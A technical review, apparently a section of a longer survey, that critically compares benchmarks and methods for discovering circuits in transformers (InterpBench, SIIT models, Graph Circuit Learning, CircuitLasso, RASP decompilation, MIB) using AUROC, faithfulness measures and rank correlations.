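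The next step is message passing, which updates each edge's representation with information from the edges that lead into or out of it. An edge's importance can depend on other edges, as in an OR gate, and a method that scores each edge separately can't represent this.

The network's final output is the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. Training compares these probabilities with the labels and gives circuit edges more weight because they are rare. If 5 of 110 edges belong to the circuit, each of the 5 counts 21 times as much as an edge outside it, so the network can't get a low loss by giving every edge a low probability.

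The developers trained on 25 models and tested on 16 from different groups. They tried 46 designs and chose one by five-fold cross-validation on the training models. The chosen design had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the test models, compared with 0.926 without message passing. Each median had a standard deviation of about 0.014 across training runs with different random seeds, so the gain of 0.02 is modest.

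The same paper adapts PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. A small network scores each edge using features of the weights that connect its two components. The scores define a random mask, the transformer runs with corrupted activations on the masked edges, and training adjusts the small network until the transformer's output matches its output on the clean run. The median edge AUROC was 0.950. Fitting the method to a model requires no labels, but the developers used labels on the 25 training models to choose among 18 settings. Someone working with an ordinary language model could reuse the chosen settings but would have no labels to check whether those settings suit that model.

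Graph Circuit Learning needs a correct label for every edge to compute its loss. A faithfulness measure can't supply these labels, because it gives one score to a whole subgraph and different subgraphs can score equally well. Circuits found by hand are too few and too unreliable to train on, and what a network learned from compiled weights would probably not transfer to trained ones. Semi-synthetic models are the best available source of labels, but they provided only 25 training models in 7 groups.

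### What the network may have learned instead

A network trained this way could learn patterns specific to how the models were trained instead of what makes an edge matter. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) produced every model in both sets, and it pushes components outside the circuit to be constant or ignored. The network could therefore learn to treat an edge as irrelevant if its clean and corrupted signals are nearly equal or its gradient is nearly zero. That rule might give poor results on a language model, where many components vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the task and small effects on the answer are common.

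Randomly placing heads within a layer removes only one shortcut. Other regularities remain because the compiler determines the layer of every step and leaves out layer normalisation.

Without message passing, a network that looks at each edge separately already reached a median of 0.926. This is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it, because an edge's own signals and gradient are also legitimate evidence. The test models were larger than the training models, which supports real learning. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges and the largest test circuit had 66, compared with 262 and 27 in training. However, one design that scored 0.931 in cross-validation, close to the chosen design's 0.942, had a median of only 0.816 on the test models. Seven groups of training models are few, and cross-validation can reward a design that happens to suit them.

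The developers separated models by program and circuit, which prevents the network from recognising a circuit it has already seen. This split doesn't test whether the network depends on how the models were made, which would require models from another source. The two InterpBench models of indirect object identification (IOI) would be a partial test, because their circuit does not come from the compiler. The developers left both out and limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models.

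### How the curve is drawn

The medians of 0.946 and 0.950 depend on how the ROC curve is drawn. The main evaluation in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* follows *MIB* in using circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and joins the points with straight lines. The paper also repeats the comparison with a point for every distinct edge score. ACDC and SP have to be run again for each setting, so they get 16 points plus the two ends of the curve.

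Scoring with all thresholds instead of ten sizes changed the ranking. With ten sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by PGExplainer and the graph network. With all thresholds, ACDC came first and PGExplainer's median fell from 0.950 to 0.887. Cross-validation also picked a different design for the graph network. The network's median was almost the same, at 0.945, but removing message passing lowered it to 0.858, so the benefit of message passing rose from 0.02 to almost 0.09.

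Ten sizes can be too coarse, for example in a graph with 110 edges. The three smallest sizes allow less than one edge, so those circuits are empty. The others allow 1, 2, 5, 11, 22, 55 and 110 edges. If the known circuit has two edges, no merging takes place, and a method ranks one of the two edges first and the other 11th, the AUROC is 0.970 with ten sizes and 0.958 with all thresholds. If the second edge drops to 12th place, it misses the circuit of 11 edges and first appears in the circuit of 22. The AUROC then falls to 0.931 with ten sizes, but only to 0.954 with all thresholds.

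The developers prefer the ten sizes because every method is then evaluated on circuits of the same size. Using all thresholds gives a more accurate area for methods that score every edge, but it means comparing their detailed curves with the 16-point curves of ACDC and SP. Since neither choice is clearly right, differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

AUROC can also be high for a method that keeps many wrong edges, since the true circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges in the median model. The graph network had an AUROC of 0.946, but when the developers allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision (the share of kept edges that belong to the circuit) was 0.534 and its median recall (the share of circuit edges kept) was 0.462. ACDC did better, with a precision of 0.708 and a recall of 0.562.

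Edge SP's median AUROC for finding the known edges, with all thresholds, was among the lowest, but its circuits matched the full model's behaviour almost as closely as ACDC's did. The graph network's circuits were much less faithful. Edge SP trains its masks to preserve the output and the graph network trains on the labels, so each did better on the measure closer to its own objective.

### Methods that don't intervene

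*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which records activations during ordinary runs and uses linear regression to predict each later activation from the earlier ones. A penalty on the size of the coefficients (the lasso) pushes most of them to zero, and the remaining ones define the edges. The method does not overwrite activations or compute gradients through the model.

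Yin and colleagues tested it on 16 InterpBench tasks and an IOI model, and report that it matches EAP and EAP-IG in accuracy while taking much less time. Their measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the discovered circuit into the true one. It requires a single circuit from each method, so the result depends on the cut-off researchers choose. It also favors methods that report very few edges. If the true circuit has two edges, a method that finds both along with three wrong ones has a distance of 3, while one that returns an empty circuit has a distance of 2.

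More importantly, InterpBench can't test whether a method separates one task's circuit from another's, because each of its models has only one circuit. Yin and colleagues aim to recover which components influence which others, and their regression between components includes no measure of the task. In a model that performs only one task, the strong dependencies between components are likely to be much the same as the task's circuit. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, so a map of its dependencies would include edges that serve tasks other than the one being studied.

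## How closely models with built-in circuits resemble trained ones

Semi-synthetic transformers exist because compiled ones are so unlike trained networks. To test whether strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes that gap, Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT models with "natural" models, small transformers that learned the same algorithmic task by ordinary training. They compared the models' weights and how the models respond to a discovery method. A good result therefore shows only that SIIT models resemble other small networks, not language models.

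### Weights and behaviour

Gupta and colleagues compared weights for only one matrix on one task. For several versions of the `frac_prevs` model, they made histograms of the weights that the first MLP block uses to write to the residual stream. They centred the weights on zero and computed the KL divergence between the histograms.

The behaviour comparison has three steps.

1. Run ACDC on a model at a series of thresholds.
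2. At each threshold, replace every component that ACDC rejects by its mean activation, and record the model's accuracy.
3. Compute the correlation between this series of accuracies and the natural model's series.

The table gives both results, including those for models that Gupta and colleagues trained with ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT), which does not constrain components outside the circuit. The correlations are averages over five tasks.

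| Model | Weights: KL divergence from the natural model | Behaviour: correlation with the natural model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The compiled model's weights clearly differ from those of the other two models, but the size of the divergence means little. Suppose a natural model spreads its weights evenly over eight bins, while a compiled model puts 99% in the bin around zero and splits the rest evenly among the other seven. The KL divergence of the natural histogram from the compiled one is then 3.65, almost all of it due to the seven nearly empty bins. In the opposite direction it is 2.0. The published values are unstable in the same way. The divergence from the compiled model is 9.83 for the SIIT model but only 6.87 for the natural model, although the SIIT and natural models diverge from each other by just 0.16.

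A histogram also ignores where each weight sits in the matrix. Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy the network's computation but leave the histogram unchanged. The natural, SIIT and IIT models all started from random weights and learned by gradient descent, so their histograms would probably look alike even if the networks worked quite differently.

The behaviour comparison is more relevant, but a correlation does not show whether the two curves are at the same level. If a natural model's accuracy at four thresholds is 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and a test model's is 0.5, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1, the correlation is a perfect 1. Accuracy also tends to fall in any model as ACDC removes more of it, which may be why even the compiled models reach a correlation of 0.57. Gupta and colleagues partly answer both objections by comparing average accuracy across thresholds on all 16 main tasks,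 where the SIIT and natural models were again the most alike. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the SIIT models' correlations with the natural models were consistently higher than those of the compiled models.

A bigger limitation is that Gupta and colleagues did not run these comparisons on their released models. They gave the natural and SIIT models the compiled model's architecture, so that extra edges would not distort the results. The released models have up to four heads per layer, some of them deliberately outside the circuit. A naturally trained model would probably make some use of these spare heads, whereas SIIT trains them to have no effect. The released models may therefore differ more from natural ones than the tested models do.

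The test also relies on ACDC, one of the methods that InterpBench is meant to evaluate. This is partly justified, because a benchmark should make discovery methods behave as they do on natural models. But ACDC might make the same mistakes on both kinds of model, and its behaviour doesn't show how gradient-based methods would behave. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models and suspected that these had hurt the performance of edge attribution patching. They report no comparison with the gradients of the natural models, which would help to show whether the problem is specific to SIIT.

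On both measures, the IIT models were slightly closer to the natural ones than the SIIT models were. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher for IIT because it does not restrict the components outside the circuit, though they consider the differences too small for a firm claim. One would expect this difference if SIIT's stricter training makes models somewhat less realistic. Ordinary training leaves many small contributions from outside the main mechanism, and SIIT has to remove them for the known circuit to be correct.

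### One task in two forms

Indirect object identification (IOI) allows a more direct comparison, because researchers found a circuit for it by hand in GPT-2 small, and a small InterpBench model has one built in. Gupta and colleagues measured each node's effect in both models as the share of swaps after which the model's answer is wrong. The figures for GPT-2 small leave out the MLP block in the first layer.

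| | Built-in circuit, inside | Built-in circuit, outside | GPT-2 small, inside | GPT-2 small, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Median | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Upper quartile | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The median circuit component has about 70 times as large an effect in the built-in circuit as in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect inside the circuit (0.028) is twice the median, so a few heads account for much of the total.

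In the small model, some thresholds separate the circuit perfectly from the rest, but no threshold does so in GPT-2 small. About a quarter of the 26 circuit heads have effects of 0.008 or less, and about a quarter of the 118 other heads have effects of 0.008 or more. A method that measured every effect exactly and used a threshold of about 0.008 would keep about 20 of the circuit heads and about 30 of the others.

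The effects of heads outside the circuit are probably smaller than they look. The measure counts every wrong answer, including those that the model gives without any swap. If GPT-2 small got 0.7% of the sentences wrong without a swap, a head that did nothing would still have a measured effect of about 0.007. Half of the heads outside the circuit have effects between 0.007 and 0.008, which fits this explanation. If it is right, most of these heads affect this task almost as little as the spare components of the small model do, and the more surprising result is that many heads inside the circuit also have little effect.

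Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. Another difference is that the built-in circuit assigns each step to a whole layer, whereas the hand-found circuit lists single heads, several of which often do the same job. Swapping one of four such heads will change fewer answers than swapping all four. Part of the 70-fold difference therefore comes from how researchers divided the two circuits into parts, but a discovery method still has to find the individual heads, so its task is no easier.

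### What language models have and these models lack

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and do very little, so results on them may not carry over to larger models.

An InterpBench model performs one task, so everything that affects its output belongs to that task. GPT-2 small continues any kind of text, and some of its components work on every prompt. For example, almost every IOI answer depends on the model's first MLP block, but the hand-found circuit leaves that block out, and Gupta and colleagues call its label unclear. A researcher must decide whether such general components are part of a task's circuit. The choice of corrupted prompts often decides this without anyone noticing, because processing that is the same for the clean and corrupted prompts has no measurable effect. Testing on a single-task model cannot show whether a method handles such components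 well.

Gupta and colleagues think a model that does only one task won't show superposition, because it has too few features to need to overlap them. In a language model, components write in overlapping directions and so interfere with each other. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude. Suppose a head reads a direction in which the circuit writes a signal of size 1, and 100 unrelated components each write a random vector of size 1. Each changes what the head reads by about 0.036, up or down, and together they change it by about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. Testing one edge at a time will turn up 100 edges that each matter slightly, but deleting all of them could change the head's input by about a third of the circuit's signal. This leaves no obvious threshold for deciding which edges to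 keep, whereas in InterpBench there usually is one.

Trained models often have several components that do the same job. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that two heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small both attend to the previous token, and the backup name movers are another example. Suppose that removing a head lowers the correct name's score by 2, but backup heads restore 1.5, an effect called self-repair. The measured effect is then 0.5, a quarter of the head's contribution. SIIT discourages this by training the model to change its answer when a circuit component carries different information. A method that underestimates redundant components could therefore score well on InterpBench and still miss much of a circuit in a language model.

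Tracr omits layer normalisation, as do the models trained on its programs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual vector and divides by its standard deviation, so everything in the residual stream affects the scale at which a component reads it. Suppose the circuit writes (2, −2, 0, 0). The standard deviation is 1.41, and the next component reads 1.41 in the first dimension. If an unrelated component adds (0, 0, 4, −4), the standard deviation rises to 3.16 and the next component reads only 0.63. Swapping the unrelated component's output could then change the answer, although that output carries no information about the task. It is debatable whether a circuit discovery method should report the edge between these two components, and the question doesn't arise in models without layer normalisation.

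GPT-2 small has about 300 times as many edges as a two-layer InterpBench model with four heads per layer, so a method with the same error rate returns about 300 times as many wrong edges. ACDC needs more runs of the model by the same factor, so a researcher may have to choose a faster but less accurate method. Linear estimates are also less reliable in deeper models, because a change in an early layer passes through more non-linear steps before it reaches the output.

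These differences interact, since superposition is more likely in a model with many tasks, and a larger model has more room for backup components. Adding one missing property at a time to a test model would show which ones make discovery methods perform worse.

### Several circuits in one model

Anders and Garriga-Alonso attempted this for the first two properties. They used SIIT to train transformers with several known circuits, more than one of which passed through the same MLP block. They hoped that sharing a block would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs. Many researchers attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to respond to several.

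They wrote four high-level models by hand:

- deciding whether the parentheses so far are balanced;
- deciding whether there are more opening than closing parentheses;
- removing repeated neighbours, so that "a a b" keeps one "a";
- removing every token that has appeared before.

The last two are InterpBench tasks with new circuits. Before choosing them, Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench models then available and found that some did not work as intended and others only memorised. They considered five of the models most robust, and all five have to move information between positions.

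Even a simple task, such as checking whether parentheses are balanced, can need a special dataset. A string is balanced if the running count of opening minus closing parentheses never falls below zero and ends at zero. "(()" fails only the second condition, and "())(" fails only the first. Random strings are almost never balanced, so a model could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". Most random strings would also fail both conditions, so swapping the result of one check would rarely change the answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a training set in which half of the strings fail exactly one condition.

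Each circuit was first trained into its own transformer to check that it was learnable, and then circuits were combined. Every input to a combined model begins with a task ID, a token indicating the task, which an otherwise unused attention head is assigned to read. The combined high-level model runs all its programs on every input and uses the task ID to select the output. Different programs' attention heads map to separate heads in the transformer, but their MLP steps can map to the same block. When training swaps a shared block, it swaps the corresponding variables of all the programs at once.

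Swapping the task ID caused the main difficulty. Suppose the base input is a string of letters and the source input is a string of parentheses. After the swap, the parenthesis program has to process the letters, including a token that is not in its vocabulary. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each unknown token with a random one from the program's vocabulary. If, as their description suggests, they did this only in the high-level model, part of the training target is noise, because the transformer still receives the original letter and has no information about which parenthesis the program received. They could instead have limited swaps to pairs of inputs from the same task, but then no swap would change the task ID, and the head that reads it would get no training signal. They could also have combined only tasks with vocabularies of the same size.

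Weighting the tasks fairly was another problem. If one task has inputs of 10 tokens and another has inputs of 15, a loss averaged over all tokens gives the longer task 60% of the weight. Anders and Garriga-Alonso avoided this by using 15-token inputs for every task. They also used only tasks that require a prediction at every position, which is closer to how language models work but ruled out many existing tasks.

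They released the trained models, but ran out of time before checking whether any neurons were polysemantic. Four small tasks may not be enough to cause superposition, which by their own account requires more features than dimensions, so they would need either many more circuits or a much narrower model. The circuits also never share attention heads, although heads in language models can take part in more than one behaviour. Unlike InterpBench, the models do provide a known circuit alongside other working circuits.

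Anders and Garriga-Alonso also point out that a failed test can be hard to interpret. They intended the models as tests for sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into separate features. If an autoencoder failed to recover the features that the circuits use, the autoencoder might be poor, or SIIT might not have trained the circuits as intended. The same doubt would arise if a circuit discovery method disagreed with the intended circuits. The more complicated the combined model, the harder it is to rule out a training failure.

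### Whether trained transformers run RASP-like programs

Most built-in circuits come from RASP programs. If ordinary training never produced anything like these programs, a test model would contain an unnatural mechanism even if it looked natural. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by trying to extract programs from transformers that learned tasks through ordinary training.

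Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP in which attention can give different weights to different positions instead of simply selecting or ignoring them. The rewriting is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. Every path through the network gets its own variable, which makes the program enormous. A one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines:

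- The program starts with two variables, the tokens and the positions.
- Each head needs four lines to compare either variable at one position with either variable at another, and two lines to carry the results forward. Four heads need 24 lines and bring the number of variables to 10.
- The MLP block adds one line and one new variable for each of these, which makes 34 lines and 20 variables.
- Each of the 20 variables needs a line to reach the output, and a bias and the final prediction add two more.

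Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives 16,201,616 lines.

Every such transformer can be written as a D-RASP program, so the question is whether a short program is enough. Huang and colleagues prune the program with trainable gates, similar to the masks of Edge Pruning, while keeping its predictions close to the original model's. They prune in stages and never write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLP blocks with simple operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query". Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same predictions as the model at every scored position.

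One study trained GPT-2-style models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. For each task, the study tried various model sizes and training settings and kept at least the model that did best on long inputs. Earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task.

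The results on the algorithmic tasks fit this idea closely. Huang and colleagues recovered a program for all eight tasks that had a model that generalised to longer inputs. No model generalised on the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens, and decompilation failed on all three. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a model that generalised, and decompilation succeeded on 9 of these.

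Some of the recovered programs are very simple. To find the most frequent character, the model averages the tokens seen so far, which gives each one's share, and returns the token with the largest share. On "b a b", the shares are 2/3 for b and 1/3 for a, so it returns b. Before pruning, the program for this task had 56 lines for the one-layer model and over 16 million for the four-layer model. Both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines. To copy a string without repeated tokens, the model labels each position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and copies the token there. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, if it has just written 23, it finds the position that follows 23 and writes 6. Language models also use this mechanism, which researchers call an induction head.

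One program closely resembles InterpBench's `pair_balance`, which compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. For brackets nested at most four deep, the model averages over all tokens so far, including the single beginning-of-sequence token, and compares the shares. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the beginning token, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the beginning token's share, so the current depth is 1.

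The trained model sorts differently from the hand-written RASP program, which counts the smaller elements to find each element's position. In the trained model, each output token attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than itself, and an MLP block then sharpens the result into a single choice. The two differ partly because the trained model writes the sorted list one number at a time, whereas the RASP program rearranges the list in one pass. But the trained model's attention also relies on graded preferences, which Tracr's yes-or-no selectors do not allow. For two of the other bracket languages, the trained models likewise gave unequal weights to opening and closing brackets, which made the resulting programs somewhat more complicated.

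Repeated training runs show how much the solution can vary. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks with successful models, using the same settings and different random seeds.

| Task | Models that generalised | Models decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
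| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

On the task of finding the most frequent character, ten models had seven different graphs after pruning, but all ran the same program, and only its place in the network changed. This supports assigning each step to a random head within its layer, as InterpBench does. But in the copying tasks the programs also differed, so a naturally trained model may use any of several algorithms, while a semi-synthetic model has to use the one its makers chose.

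Decompilation failed to produce a program for five models of formal languages that worked on long inputs, because these models depended on the non-linear part of layer normalisation. One of them recognises brackets nested at most three deep, although decompilation worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can fine-tune trained language models to work with linear layer normalisation with little loss of performance, so this dependence may be avoidable. But some small transformers evidently use layer normalisation to compute, which models without it cannot do.

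Models that did not generalise were usually harder to simplify. Even with the original layer normalisation in place, pruning usually left their graphs fairly dense. Huang and colleagues tested six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and required the programs to match them only on short inputs. This worked for three of the models. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once layer normalisation was linear. A model can therefore do its task almost perfectly on short inputs even when this method can't find a short program for it.

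The stage of training also matters. After 1,400 steps, a model learning to copy strings without repeated tokens had 99.9% accuracy on training lengths and 81% on the longest inputs, but it could not be decompiled. The finished model had 99.1% accuracy on the longest inputs and could be decompiled. Semi-synthetic models are perhaps most like models at the end of a successful training run, which have settled on a clean solution.

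One weakness of this evidence is that Huang and colleagues identify programs by pruning, so theirs is the same kind of method as the discovery methods that built-in circuits are meant to test. A program that matches a model on 90% of inputs could still work differently from the model, as a small faithful subgraph can. This is less likely for the simplest tasks, where the recovered programs agree with the ones theorists had predicted.

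Huang and colleagues make no claim about language models. They think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied, but that the model might contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads, found in many language models, are the best evidence for this, since they do the same thing as the program for copying strings without repeats. For behaviours that depend on many weak heuristics, a RASP program is probably a poor model of the circuit, and neither compiling the program nor using SIIT makes it a better model.

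## Whether success on known circuits predicts success on natural models

Researchers test discovery methods on known circuits to learn which methods to trust on language models. They can use a method's failure on known circuits to predict that it will also fail on large natural models, or its success to predict that it will succeed there. Either prediction can hold without the other.

Suppose 20 out of 100 methods work on language models. Of these 20, 18 pass a test on known circuits, but so do 40 of the 80 methods that don't work. Of the 58 methods that pass, 18 work on language models, or 31%. Of the 42 that fail, only 2 work, or 5%. In this example, failing the test nearly rules a method out, because working methods rarely fail it. Passing only raises a method's chances from 20% to 31%, because half of the methods that don't work also pass.

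### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", by which they mean that if a method can't retrieve accurate circuits in their models, it won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

The term "worst case" is confusing here, because it usually means the hardest case, and a method that passes the hardest case should work everywhere. InterpBench is supposed to be an easy case that any good method should pass. The argument that a method which fails on InterpBench will also fail on language models therefore assumes that InterpBench models are easier in every respect that matters. Their lack of superposition, backup components and layer normalisation supports this assumption, but their gradients are very small, so a method that needs informative gradients could fail on InterpBench and work on a language model.

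The argument also switches between accuracy (whether a circuit contains the edges in the answer key) and faithfulness (whether it reproduces the model's behaviour). *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports both for its 16 semi-synthetic test models, and the table gives the averages for the five standard methods. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

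| Method | Edge AUROC | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.168 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.847 | 0.047 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.819 | 0.138 |

Edge subnetwork probing recovered the known edges less well than EAP, but its circuits were far more faithful. Since a method with a low AUROC for edge recovery can still find faithful circuits in the same models, a low AUROC is weak evidence that the method's circuits in a language model will be unfaithful.

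### Edge attribution patching as a test case

EAP looks like a counterexample to the worst-case argument. It did worse than the other four methods on the 16 main InterpBench models, but it had beaten ACDC on two of the three hand-found circuits that Syed and colleagues used as references. Either the InterpBench test underestimated EAP, or the comparison with hand-found circuits overestimated it.

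There is good evidence that the test was unfair to EAP. In the rerun by *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, EAP's median AUROC came close to ACDC's, although 15 of the 16 models came from InterpBench. EAP also did well on the semi-synthetic model in *MIB*, where its three versions scored between 0.73 and 0.78 and the best of ten methods scored 0.81. The original result may therefore reflect how Gupta and colleagues ran and scored EAP, or the particular models, rather than a general weakness of EAP on known circuits.

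There is also evidence that comparison with reference circuits overstated EAP's performance. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits could overlap about equally with a reference and still differ in faithfulness, so agreement with a reference can hide a weakness. Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small without using a reference circuit and found that EAP's circuits were much less faithful than ACDC's, as the InterpBench scores predicted.

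Most of these results could be explained if EAP ranks edges well overall but often misses an edge that its circuit needs. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of four edges from the input to the output. A method that finds three of them has a recall of 75%, but its circuit passes on no information about the input, so its faithfulness is zero. This would explain why EAP did well against hand-found references and in the rerun, which both used AUROC, but badly in the tests of faithfulness. The only result it would not explain is EAP's low AUROC in the original InterpBench experiment.

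EAP is thus a poor counterexample, because it has a weakness on natural models. But it shows that a low AUROC from a single experiment is not enough to reject a method. Rejecting a method is much safer when it does badly on both AUROC and faithfulness in more than one set-up.

### One known circuit and four language models

Testing whether success on known circuits predicts success on natural models requires scores for the same methods on both. *MIB* provides these scores. For the natural models, it evaluated methods on GPT-2 small and three newer open-weight language models, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. *MIB* left out combinations where a model could not do the task or a method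 needed too much compute.

They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

```
f(C)  =  ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )
```

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the corrupted prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully corrupted model and 2 for the circuit, then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

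The developers computed f for circuits of ten sizes and drew a curve through the results. The CMD is the area between this curve and the line f = 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The two measures differ when a circuit outperforms the model. If a circuit leaves out heads that lower the probability of the correct answer, m might rise to 6 and f to 1.25. This improves the CPR but adds an error of 0.25 to the CMD.

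The developers note that these two areas have no known best or worst value for a language model. They trained the IOI model with a built-in circuit, so there they could count right and wrong edges instead, and report each method's edge AUROC.

The table compares this AUROC with the CMD on natural models. The last column gives the average published CMD over all 11 model-task combinations, for the methods that the developers ran on all of them.

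| Method | Known IOI circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen on IOI, CMD | All 11 combinations, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| EAP, optimised replacements | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
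| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuron attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Neuron attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges, as edge subnetwork probing does. The two neuron methods apply EAP's calculation to single dimensions of a component's output. The "optimised replacements" are fixed vectors trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible when they replace an activation. *MIB*'s table doesn't include ACDC, which did best on InterpBench.

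Information flow routes is the clearest case of success on a known circuit that did not carry over to natural models. It scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without intervening on the model. On the known circuit it tied at 0.71 with the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. On IOI in Qwen its CMD was 0.69, barely better than random scores, while EAP-IG's was 0.02. On IOI in Gemma and Llama it did worse than random. Similarity may be a good guide in a single-task model, where most strong signals belong to that task, but a poor one in a language model that does many things at once.

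Edge activation patching, by contrast, did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the lowest CMD of all the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. It measures the exact effect of corrupting each edge by itself. The developers suggest that it didn't always do best because it is slow and so ran on fewer examples, and because the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing several at once.

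The second reason does not explain this contrast well. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which make the effects of single edges misleading, whereas strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) discourages them. Edge activation patching should therefore have done worse on GPT-2 small than on the known circuit. A shortage of examples is a more plausible cause, because EAP with corrupted activations only estimates the effects that edge activation patching measures, yet it scored 0.73 on the known circuit. If so, edge activation patching failed on the known circuit mainly because of the set-up, and the failure is little evidence about the method.

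The results for neuron methods support the prediction about failure. These methods did poorly on the known circuit, and their average CMD on natural models was much higher than that of gradient-based edge methods. *MIB* attributes the poor results on natural models to how it measures circuit size. Including a neuron counts as including a fraction of every edge that leaves its component, so a neuron method reaches the limit on edges quickly.

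### How well the two rankings agree

The Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives correlations computed from *MIB*'s published IOI scores, first for all ten methods and then without edge activation patching, whose result on the known circuit is doubtful.

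| Rankings compared | Ten methods | Nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit (AUROC) and GPT-2 small (CMD) | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit (AUROC) and Qwen (CMD) | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small (CMD) and Qwen (CMD) | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The methods' ranking on the known circuit is unrelated to their ranking on GPT-2 small but fairly strongly related to their ranking on Qwen. Across the seven methods that the developers ran on every natural model, the correlation between AUROC on the known circuit and average CMD is 0.47.

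These correlations are very uncertain. With ten methods, the 95% interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.65 to 0.61, and the interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.03 to 0.91. With seven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The true uncertainty is larger because the methods are not independent, since three are EAP with different replacement values and two are versions of EAP-IG. The column for the known circuit also comes from a single model, on which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

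Removing one method raised the correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 small from −0.03 to 0.35. Replacing CMD with CPR lowered the correlation between the known circuit and Qwen from 0.65 to 0.27, although both measures come from the same kind of faithfulness curve.

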